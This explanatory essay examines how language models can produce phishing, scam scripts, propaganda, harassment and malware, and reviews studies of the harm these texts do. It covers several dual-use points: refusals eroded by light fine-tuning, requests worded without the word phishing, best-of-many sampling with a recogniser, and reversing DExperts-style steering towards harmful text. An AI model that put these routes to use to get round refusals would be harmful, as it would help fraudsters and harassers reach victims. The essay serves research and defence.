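# Phishing, Scams, Propaganda, Harassment and Malicious Code: When the Text a Model Writes Is Itself the Harm

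## When is a text itself the harm?

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text and writes new text on request. Most requests are for ordinary things, such as letters, summaries or code. But the model can also write phishing emails, which pose as messages from a bank or an employer to get the reader's password, and scam scripts, which fraudsters follow to talk people out of their money. It can write propaganda articles, which mislead the public for a political end, and harassment messages, which are meant to frighten or degrade the recipient. It can also write malicious code, which steals, spies or destroys when it runs on someone's machine.

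A model needs exposure to scams and similar texts to be much help to someone checking whether an email is fraudulent, but if it writes them for anyone who asks, it also helps fraudsters. Researchers have therefore tried to train models that understand these texts but do not produce them on request, mostly by changing their training text.

### Artifacts and instructions

A harmful artifact is a text that does harm by being sent, published or run, with no further expertise needed from the person who uses it. A finished phishing email, for example, only has to be sent. A document that describes how to make a biological weapon is different, because whoever holds it still has to get the materials, do laboratory work that most people cannot do, and carry out an attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several AI companies added safeguards to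 models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The fear is that the text makes up for skill a novice lacks, though the novice may still lack a lot of skill after reading it.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) makes an earlier, related distinction. It uses "instance harm" for a single output that is harmful on its own, such as a slur, and "distributional harm" for outputs that do harm only in aggregate, such as a model's tendency to call doctors "he". A harassment message is a clear instance harm. Propaganda is harder to classify because one misleading article may do very little harm, while a thousand of them may do a good deal.

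The distinction also matters morally. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that occur through someone else's free action. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. A harmful artifact, such as a phishing email, falls somewhere between the two. The user still has to send it, so the harm passes through another person's choice, but the model is closer to a locksmith who cuts the key to a particular house and hands it to a stranger than to one who teaches a class.

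Lists of forbidden content often don't separate text that is itself harmful from text that helps someone plan harm. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts harassing and hateful content in the same list as content useful for planning attacks. According to *HarmThoughts* (2026), existing safety taxonomies typically sort outputs by topic, such as fraud or malware, or as safe or unsafe. A lecture on how phishing works would then be in the same category as a phishing email ready to send.

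### What each text still needs

Even an artifact needs something from the world before it hurts anyone, and the five kinds differ in how much.

| Text | What must still happen |
|---|---|
| Harassment message | The target reads it |
| Phishing email | Someone supplies an address and a working link or attachment, and the reader falls for it |
| Scam script | Someone holds a conversation with the victim, and has a way to collect the money |
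| Propaganda article | A channel carries it to an audience, usually along with many others like it |
| Malicious code | It reaches a target machine and runs there |

A threat takes effect once the person it names has read it, while the other kinds of text on the list depend more on something outside the text. The link in a phishing email has to lead somewhere, usually to a copy of a login page, though making that copy takes far less skill than making a weapon. A scam script covers only the sender's half of an exchange, and the victim will say things the script doesn't cover. If a chatbot also holds the conversation, there is almost no difference between writing the text and using it.

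Malicious code fits the definition worst. Some of it is finished software that does damage when someone opens a file. Other code works only against a weakness in a particular system, and finding that weakness can take expertise, which makes this code more like the weapon instructions. However, the same models may also be able to find the weakness. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that AI systems can discover software vulnerabilities as well as generate harmful code.

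So whether a text is itself the harm is a matter of degree, and it also depends on the setting. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that context of use plays a key role in whether content is harmful. Sending a phishing email to a stranger is a crime, but a company can use the same email to train its staff. Only measurement can show how much of the damage comes from the wording and how much from the targeting and delivery.

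### How a model learns to write and to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works by next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. To learn, the model predicts each token in existing documents and receives a penalty called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is almost zero if the model gave that token a probability close to 100%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the total loss.

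Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives its scale as hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, from books, code repositories, web pages and archives. Nobody reads through all of this text, and it includes scams and abuse. When it includes a phishing email, the model is trained to predict each of the email's words, which is close to training it to write one.

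Pretraining produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. In an explainer from the University of New Mexico, two versions of a small model receive the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version treats the message as text to continue, while the post-trained version replies to the person.

Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Developers train the base model on example conversations. They commonly then score its answers with a second model, built to imitate human preferences, and adjust the first model towards answers that score highly. During post-training, the model usually also learns to refuse some requests. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues generated many sample refusals to requests for harassment, malware, fraud and disinformation.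 In each, the assistant acknowledges the request, says it cannot help, explains what is wrong with the request and offers a harmless alternative if there is one.

### What a model can write and what it tends to write

A model's capability is what it can produce under the most favourable prompting or further training. Its propensity is what it tends to produce in ordinary use. Refusal training changes propensity but may leave capability largely unchanged.

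Maini and colleagues post-trained a small, conventionally pretrained model to refuse harmful requests, and it then complied with almost none of those in their test. After a little more training on harmless school mathematics problems, it complied with 38.8% of the test requests. Mathematics problems don't teach a model to write harmful text, so it already had that ability, and its training to refuse was easily weakened.

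Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the difference between capability and propensity mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply the chance changes, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain band. They tested this on traits such as risk aversion, but it also seems to fit refusal well. A model with too weak a tendency to refuse will write a scam, while a model with too strong a tendency won't tell a worried pensioner why the message on their phone is a scam.

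Capability is hard to measure because a test only shows what a model did under the conditions somebody tried. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a warning from cognitive science that a single success or failure does not prove whether a capacity is present. Testers usually measure propensity by running a set of prompts and reporting one overall rate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that such rates depend on the mix of situations in the test and confuse propensity with capability. A weak model may look well behaved because its malicious code never runs.

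The most common metric in this field is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Testers may make the requests plainly or disguise them to get around refusals. A judge, often another language model, decides which replies count as compliance. The rate is closer to a measure of propensity when the requests are plain and closer to a measure of capability when the attacks are determined, so two attack success rates can measure different things.

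*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly unequal numbers of tries can distort a comparison between attack methods. In one real comparison, one method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. If a model complies with a request with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A model that complies one time in a hundred therefore has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries.

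The test requests can be faulty too. Chouldechova and colleagues went through a published set of "harmful" prompts and found that only one of the ten on political activities clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbade. Then there is the judge. The rate that a test reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate of compliance, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two models both comply exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The test still reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

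*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared what different models produce when they fail in the category of harassment. DeepSeek produced a step-by-step guide to harassing someone, while Kimi produced a coercive narrative filled with realistic personal details. An attack success rate counts each as one failure, so it misses that only Kimi's output resembles a message ready to send.

### Recognising a text and producing one

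Understanding here means being able to recognise a harmful text, explain how it works and respond to it well. Generation on request means producing a working one when someone asks. People often do the first without the second, as when a fraud investigator spots scam letters but never writes one. Ordinary model training does not aim to separate the two abilities, and each needs its own test.

Linear probes are a common test of a model's understanding. As a model processes a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher collects the activations for many texts with known labels, say "toxic" and "not toxic", and trains a simple classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. If it labels new texts correctly, the activations contain the information in an easily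 readable form. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from the twelfth layer of the small model Llama-3-8B.

A good probe score does not mean that the model uses the information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) altered a model's activations at one place in a text and asked the model where the change was. A probe could recover the location even when the model answered incorrectly. A bad score is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot read, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

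Asking the model directly whether a request is harmful can also mislead. In a test from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a model had to explain what was harmful about a request for help building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Its explanation was that the project would be expensive and take a long time. A test that accepts "yes, this is harmful" without an explanation would miss this mistake.

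Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, measured both understanding and generation in the same models. For understanding, they trained linear probes on 8,000 online comments and tested them on 2,000 more. For generation, they had each model continue 2,000 openings and used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. This design is sensible for abusive language but incomplete for most of the five kinds of text. A continuation test measures what a model writes when nobody has asked for harmful text, which is different from what it writes when somebody asks for a scam. Toxicity scorers are also likely to miss a good phishing email, because they detect insults and threats and the email is polite.

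Researchers have tried four main ways of handling harmful text in training:

- Filtering removes harmful documents or tokens from the training data.
- Rephrasing replaces a harmful document with a rewritten version that explains its subject and its dangers.
- Labelling keeps the harmful text and adds a marker or a statement that says what it is or why it is there.
- Loss masking leaves the harmful tokens in place for the model to read, but drops the penalty for failing to predict them.

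## How much of the harm does the text do?

Researchers use all four methods to stop a model from writing harmful text. How much that protects people depends on whether criminals were short of text. A fraudster who has a good script but nobody to talk to the victims gains little from a second script. The useful comparison is therefore between what criminals achieve with a model's text and what they would have achieved with a person's text, or with none.

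### Phishing

The largest experiment to make this comparison for personalised emails took place at a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to about 7,700 employees as part of the university's security training and counted how many clicked the link. Some employees got the same generic email, and others got one tailored to them, a technique security researchers call spear phishing.

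To tailor the emails, a program searched the web for each person's address and saved the first five pages. Small language models then picked out details about the person from those pages, condensed them into a profile, chose a plausible sender from a list and wrote the email. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing each email.

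| Email | Writer | Emails delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic | Model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised | Model | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised | Person | 99 | 24.2% |

Whether a person or a model wrote the generic emails made almost no difference to the click rate, which was 3.9% overall. The person's version was a password-reset message adapted from earlier trainings, so an attacker willing to send everyone the same email doesn't seem to need a model.

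Personalisation helped, though probably by less than the near tripling reported in the paper's abstract. The team could only personalise emails to people with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. But the team also sent generic emails to a random sample of 547 people who did have public information, and 32 of them clicked, or about 6%. Among people with public information, then, the models' personalisation raised the click rate from about 6% to about 10%.

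The expert did much better than the models, getting 24 clicks from 100 emails. Only 99 of those emails arrived, so the true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%. However, the emails took the expert nearly twelve hours. The models produced 330 clicks at about $0.03 per email, or roughly $120 in total. An attacker who needs only one person in an organisation to click would probably choose the models.

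The people with the most information online were the least likely to click on the models' emails, at 6.3% against about 12% for everyone else. When the profiles were long, the models paraphrased more and kept less closely to the details that would have made the email feel personal. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with their email.

The university set its spam filter to let the emails through, so the experiment didn't measure how many would normally be delivered. That may not matter much, since the university's security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the team tested them against the attack. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, suggests that the true effect is larger, because the models were simple and the recipients had received security training and knew a test was coming.

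A smaller experiment found no gap between models and experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had helped with. Each group had only about 25 people, so one click changes a group's rate by about four points, and the experiment can't rule out a fairly large difference in either direction. The result still suggests that models can sometimes match experts, even though the expert did better at the German university.

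In September 2026, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that people were more likely to fall for AI-generated scams (28%) than for human-written ones (21%), citing research at Brigham Young University in Utah. The paper's conclusions are more cautious. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; final version August 2026) gave 25 people twelve printed text messages each, six written by GPT-4 and six by students. Participants sorted the messages by how convincing they were and marked the point above which they would click.

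Nobody clicked on anything, and GPT-4's lead of 6.7 percentage points over the students could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's favour. KSL also reported that AI matched or beat humans 80% of the time. The figure in the final paper is 72%, since GPT-4 did better with 12 of the 25 people and tied with the students on six, while the students did better with seven.

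The human writers at the two universities were very different, which may explain why the results look contradictory. At Brigham Young they were students who wrote up to four messages in about 15 minutes, for extra credit, from a one-line description of the target. In Germany the writer was a specialist who could read five web pages and decide what to use. A model can write about as well as a hurried student and still fall short of a specialist. The experiments also measured different outcomes. One asked people whether they would click on a printed message, and the other recorded whether they clicked on a real one at work. Neither experiment used a model close to the best of 2026, so the specialist's advantage may already be gone.

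Francia and colleagues also found that the topic of a message mattered more than who wrote it. Participants said they would click on 38% of the messages about their job, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about things they had posted on social media. The gap between job messages and the others is about three times as large as the gap between GPT-4's messages and the students'.

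Phishing used to be limited by the labour of researching each target and writing something new for each one, rather than by a lack of wording. A model greatly reduces that labour. Refusals may not hinder phishers much. Czybik and colleagues asked their email-writing model for a short, professional and appealing email with a link, and their instructions never used the word phishing, although they had first trained the model on sample phishing emails.

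### Scams

A scam can take weeks of conversation, so labour matters even more than it does in phishing. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online, then steers them into a fake investment. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia.

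The interviews suggest that the syndicates already had all the text they wanted. Workers followed detailed playbooks, and one survivor described copying and pasting from scripts. The fake investment website was also easy to get, as another survivor had heard that a copy cost a little over $200. The syndicates spent most on people. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% contacted strangers and built trust by text before senior staff took over to extract the money.

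All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish drafts, write replies from the chat history and translate. Translation may be where the text itself made the most difference, because it let workers approach victims in languages they couldn't write. None described a scam that models ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

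To test whether a model could do the trust-building, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the program and about four (18%) for the human. They also reported trusting the program more.

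The result is striking, but the experiment was very small and doesn't show that AI is a better scammer than people. The human partners were recruits from a university with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice. The human partners also suggested a puzzle game while the program suggested a productivity tool, so some of the gap may come from which app people would rather have. The volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, which real victims don't, and nobody was asking them for money.

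It is also unclear how much of the program's success came from its wording. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to it, and one described it as a very good listener. A patient partner who is always interested may win trust whatever words it uses. Volunteers would have recognized a plain chatbot, so the team wrapped the models in software that delayed replies, added small typing mistakes, remembered earlier conversations and restarted those that had gone quiet.

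The friendliness of the messages makes these scams hard to filter out of training data. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting conversations, covering the stages before any talk of payment, and ran them through three commercial filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2.0% of the romance conversations, and every one of those romance flags was a mistake about a harmless message. Even if a developer removed every known scam script from the training data, the model could probably still do this part of the work, because it only involves writing kind messages.

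Finding victims is a separate task from writing the scripts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that its investigators called "Date Bait", in which targeted social media advertisements seem to have been a key driver of engagement. Scripts were therefore the easiest part of these scams to obtain. Reaching people and then talking to them for weeks took more resources, and a model can take over much of the talking.

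### Propaganda

Researchers can test the wording of propaganda on its own by giving people an article and then asking what they believe. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, which surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. The researchers took six articles from real covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles on the same topics.

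Among people who had not read a propaganda article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make the intended claim. After a person removed them, the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was 1.8 points, which could have been chance. With a little human help, a long-obsolete model therefore wrote propaganda about as persuasive as the propagandists' own. The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, though, so they were not a very high standard to match.

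Later experiments had mostly similar results. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written text changes people's beliefs at least as much as text by non-experts and can match text by experts. Models may have a larger advantage in conversation. In one experiment, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved 17 percentage points after they talked with an AI system and 9 points after they talked with other people.

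These experiments gave people the article to read, whereas a real propagandist has to find readers. Evidence from real campaigns is therefore more informative about harm, although it is messier. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, the site copied its articles from other outlets almost word for word. Then it began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because the site published some articles with parts of the model's instructions still in them.

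After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period beforehand, on a wider range of topics. To test whether the articles had also become more persuasive, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets changed people's minds, with no significant difference between them, and people found the site equally credible. Other things may have changed at the site in the same month, so the model may not account for all of the extra output.

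DC Weekly shows how little the text can matter. Its operators already had plenty of articles before they used a model, because they stole them. Most of the articles probably served to make the site look real, while the operation's main work was spreading about a dozen invented stories. One claimed that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media, and their audiences helped the story spread more than better writing could have.

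OpenAI came to a similar view of campaigns that used its models. In the February 2026 report that covers Date Bait, it concluded that AI-generated content did not seem to be the decisive factor in how much engagement posts got, and that the popularity of the accounts posting them was probably more important. OpenAI also found that most posts from a campaign against the company itself got little or no observable engagement, and it put that campaign in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an operation spreads. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product made little difference, and it can only report on the operations it catches. Still, its findings fit with those of Wack and colleagues, who had no such interest.

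Some operators also use models for tasks other than writing the text. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts used to ask ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. A model that refused to write propaganda but wrote this code would still help with the harder part of the job.

Large volumes of generated text can also expose a campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines French articles attributed to the Storm-1516 influence campaign and lists leaked prompts and repetitive wording as signs that a model wrote them. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) finds that small models on ordinary hardware can produce consistent political messages in the voice of an invented person, and that this consistency makes the messages easier to detect. He concludes that defenders should put less effort into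 restricting access to models and more into finding and disrupting campaigns.

For now, finding an audience for propaganda seems to be much harder than writing it. There would be more reason to worry about the text if models could tailor propaganda to each reader, as they do with phishing. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a review of the research, notes that early experiments cast doubt on whether such tailoring is more persuasive, but that more recent evidence for it is stronger.

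### Harassment

The evidence on harassment is thin and comes mostly from case reports rather than experiments with a comparison group. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI judged these operations to be part of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

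The case is weak evidence of what generated messages add, since the requests that Bloomberg Government describes were for planning and office work. The operation does seem to have depended on staff and money. A refusal from one model may also have done little to hinder it, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the Chinese operator used more than one AI model.

Without better evidence, one can only reason from how harassment works. A threat can do harm just by being read, but almost anyone can write one, so someone who wants to frighten one person has little need of a model. A model would save a lot of labour in a long campaign, where somebody has to write hundreds of different messages that sound as if they come from different people, or work the target's personal details into each one. Most recipients ignore a phishing email, but nearly every abusive message that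 gets read does some harm, so the damage from harassment could grow almost in proportion to the number of messages.

### Malicious code

There is little evidence on what model-written malware has done in use, and some of it is out of date. IT Brew (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had disrupted state-linked and criminal groups that were trying to produce malware with ChatGPT. The company saw no evidence that attackers were getting new offensive capabilities from its models.

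Malware doesn't have to be "novel" to do damage. If a model writes a standard password-stealing program for someone who can't code, skilled attackers gain nothing, but that person can now steal passwords. The finding also covers only what OpenAI could see on its own service, and it includes no figures for infected machines or stolen money. Models have become much better at hacking since then.

Anyone with criminal contacts could get familiar kinds of malware from someone else, much as the scam compounds bought their fake websites, so writing the code was probably not their main obstacle. They still had to get the program onto the victim's machine, and phishing is a common way to do that. A model that personalises emails cheaply may therefore help a malware gang more than one that writes the malware.

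Code that exploits an unknown flaw can work even if nobody at the target makes a mistake, whereas even the best-written phishing email depends on its reader making one. Few people can write such code, so a model that writes it on request would give most attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.

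## Why is knowing how to write such a text so close to producing it?

Models that understand scams can usually write them, partly because next-token prediction "inherently entangles" the two abilities, as Wang and colleagues put it. But the abilities might stay close even if the training text contained no scams. Arguments for this come from philosophy, probability theory, the resemblance between harmful and harmless texts, and what a model can learn from descriptions.

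### Knowing how and being able

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He thought no list of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. He also argued that the opposite view leads to a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out. Considering a fact is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act required someone to first consider a fact intelligently, that act would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin.

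Ryle thought that understanding a performance draws on the same know-how as giving one. Someone who can't play chess can watch a game but can't tell which moves are clever. If Ryle was right, a model that understands scams already has some of the skill of writing them. It may not have all of that skill, because Ryle accepted that a good drama critic may be a poor actor.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. They answered the regress by noting that people use facts without stopping to consider them, as when someone turns a doorknob on the way out of a room. On their view, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. A beginner could learn this fact by watching a cyclist, so they add that she must know it under a "practical mode of presentation" (roughly,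 in a form she can act on). Some critics suspect that this is Ryle's know-how under another name. Brandt (2025), in *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, argues that the two positions are less clearly opposed than philosophers usually assume.

Stanley and Williamson give the example of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a complex stunt but can't perform it. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, cites a survey in which 81% of 190 people agreed with that description of such an instructor. Barker thinks they mean only that he knows how one does the stunt. If he has severe arthritis, there is no way for him to do it, so he can't know of one. If his skis are broken, he has the ability and lacks only the equipment. Shieber, in *What our Rylean Ancestors Knew*, describes the instructor's knowledge as a capacity for recognition: when he sees several ways of skiing a course, he can reliably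 say which is fastest.

Developers would like a model to be like a ski instructor who can teach and judge a stunt but can't perform it. The instructor teaches with words but would have to perform the stunt with his body. A language model uses words both to explain a scam message and to write one, so an explanation that is detailed enough becomes the message.

One account of practical knowledge in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits language models especially well. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a system can already carry out. On this account, anyone who represents a task this way can do it. A language model's smallest operation is to output one token, and it can output any token in its vocabulary, so nothing like a missing limb can stop it from writing a text it knows how to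 write.

A model that can output every token could still lack the skill to combine them well, just as someone who can press every key on a piano may be unable to play. It could also lack a good connection between the part that reads and the part that produces. *GENIUS* (2026) found that image models often answered questions about a request correctly and then failed to draw what it asked for. The researchers suspect that too little of the understanding reaches the component that draws, and call this "know-but-cannot-draw". A text model usually reads and writes with the same network, so this gap is less likely to appear by accident. Loss masking is roughly an attempt to create it on purpose.

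Training a model to refuse harmful requests is less reliable than the model being unable to fulfil them. Philosophers distinguish having a general ability from being able to use it in particular circumstances. A pianist who has lost her arms, for example, may still have the general ability to play. A model that refuses is less restricted than she is. Maini and colleagues' model was more like a pianist who had agreed not to play, since it lost many of its refusals after a little training on school mathematics.

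### A writer plus a recogniser

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a more exact argument. Let *x* be a text and let *h* mean that the text is harmful in some particular way, such as being a phishing email. Then

p(x|h) = p(x) × p(h|x) / p(h).

Here p(x) is the chance that a model writes the text when nobody steers it, p(h|x) is the chance that the text is harmful, which a recogniser estimates, and p(h) is the share of harmful texts among everything the model writes. The left side, p(x|h), is the chance of getting that text from a program that writes only harmful ones. So anyone with a fluent model and a good recogniser can build a generator of harmful text, most simply by having the model write many drafts and keeping those the recogniser flags.

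Suppose the recogniser catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a share *b* of all drafts is harmful, it takes 1/(0.9*b*) drafts on average to get one that is harmful and flagged. The share of flagged drafts that are really harmful is

0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*)).

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this formula to explain why precision falls sharply when correct answers are rare.

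| Harmful drafts | Drafts needed per hit | Flagged drafts that are harmful | Flagged drafts to check per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 6 | 96% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,111 | 8% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 million | 0.009% | 11,000 |

The middle row is still practical for an attacker, since a person could read twelve emails in a few minutes. Even at the $0.03 per email that Czybik and colleagues paid, which included researching the target, 1,111 drafts would cost about $33. If only one draft in a million is harmful, the cost rises to about $33,000, and somebody has to read 11,000 false alarms. A developer can try to lower the share of harmful drafts by removing harmful text from the training data, but an attacker can raise it by asking for something close to what he wants.

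Throwing away whole drafts is wasteful, and researchers have found a way to use the recogniser while the model is still writing. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained recognisers that look at an unfinished text and predict whether the finished one will have a chosen property, *a*. At each step the writing model proposes its 200 likeliest next tokens. The program multiplies each token's probability by the recogniser's estimate for the text with that token added, rescales the results and picks from them:

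P(next token | text so far, *a*) ∝ P(*a* | text so far + next token) × P(next token | text so far).

They tried this on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, the model had to write a second that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. GPT2-Medium, a small model, never managed this by itself. With three recognisers, one for each requirement, it succeeded 44% of the time, while a version they had trained further for the task succeeded 21% of the time. The recognisers had learned from ten million texts written by the same model, and those texts contained almost no correct couplets. Adding recognisers therefore let the model do something it had seemed unable to do.

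The couplets also became somewhat less grammatical, according to an automatic score. A rival method that also relied on recognisers never succeeded, apparently because those for metre and rhyme were very poor. Yang and Klein's method also needs the model's token probabilities, which are available to anyone who downloads a model but often not to chatbot users.

Developers have mainly used such methods to keep models away from bad text. Wang and colleagues describe DExperts (2021), which trains one "good" and one "bad" expert model and shifts the main model's token probabilities towards the good one. Reversing the arithmetic would shift them towards the bad one. Wang and colleagues warn that such steering leaves the harmful ability in place, and that people who have the model's weights can tamper with the controls.

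The main weakness of the Bayes argument is that recognising a category is easier than recognising quality. A recogniser trained on labelled phishing emails will also flag bad ones that would fool nobody. Suppose one draft in five is a phishing email but only one phishing email in ten is any good. An attacker then needs about 56 drafts to collect ten flagged phishing emails, one of which is good. He can't use the recogniser to pick it out, but he could send all ten.

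If a developer released a model that recognised scams perfectly but never wrote one, an attacker could still use it to pick out the scams from another model's drafts. This only works if the other model sometimes writes scams, so it doesn't prove that understanding alone is enough to produce them.

### How little separates harmful text from harmless text

A phishing email is usually an ordinary account notice with a false premise. A genuine notice from an IT department might say that a password is about to expire, give a link for changing it and name a deadline. A phishing email can contain exactly the same sentences, even though the password isn't about to expire and the link leads to a thief's website. A model that had seen enough office email could therefore write a phishing email without ever having seen one.

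Czybik and colleagues' instructions, which never mentioned phishing, partly support this, but the model had already been trained on sample phishing emails, so it isn't a clean test. The friendly early messages of a romance scam are another example. Llama Guard 3 almost never flagged them.

The Bayes argument is weaker when harmful and genuine texts are very similar. If a phishing email can be identical to a genuine notice, no recogniser can tell them apart by reading the text. But then an attacker doesn't need a recogniser, since he can ask for a genuine notice and change the link.

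Propaganda imitates the form of news in the same way. A model that can write a news report about a politician buying a yacht can write one about a purchase that never happened. A program that steals saved passwords reads files and sends data over a network, as backup software does, but it is theft because the machine's owner didn't agree to it. Threats and insults differ more from everyday writing, but thrillers are full of them, and a model that can write a convincing villain's lines can direct them at a real person just by adding a name.

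However, a model that writes harmless text well won't necessarily write the harmful version well, even though the two are similar. Criminals learn by trial and error which excuses people believe and when to ask for money. A model that had seen only honest correspondence might write a scam that is fluent but unsophisticated.

### Learning from descriptions

A model might learn some of that craft from texts that describe scams without containing one. Banks and police forces warn that fraudsters create urgency, pose as relatives and ask for payment in gift cards. These warnings are meant to protect people, but they also list the elements of a scam.

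Whether someone can act on a description depends partly on what they can already do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man called Charlie who learns to change a light bulb by reading a manual. He can already use his hands, so he only needs the instructions. A beginner who has only heard an explanation of swimming, however, may still drown. A fluent model that reads a description of a scam is in a position like Charlie's, because it can already write persuasive messages.

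Some of Chen and colleagues' results support this comparison. When models were given a rule such as "contains a double letter" and wrote a program to apply it, they scored about 0.99 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong items. So models can turn a short, clear description into a program that works almost perfectly. But they had the rule available as they wrote, which is easier than recalling a description from training.

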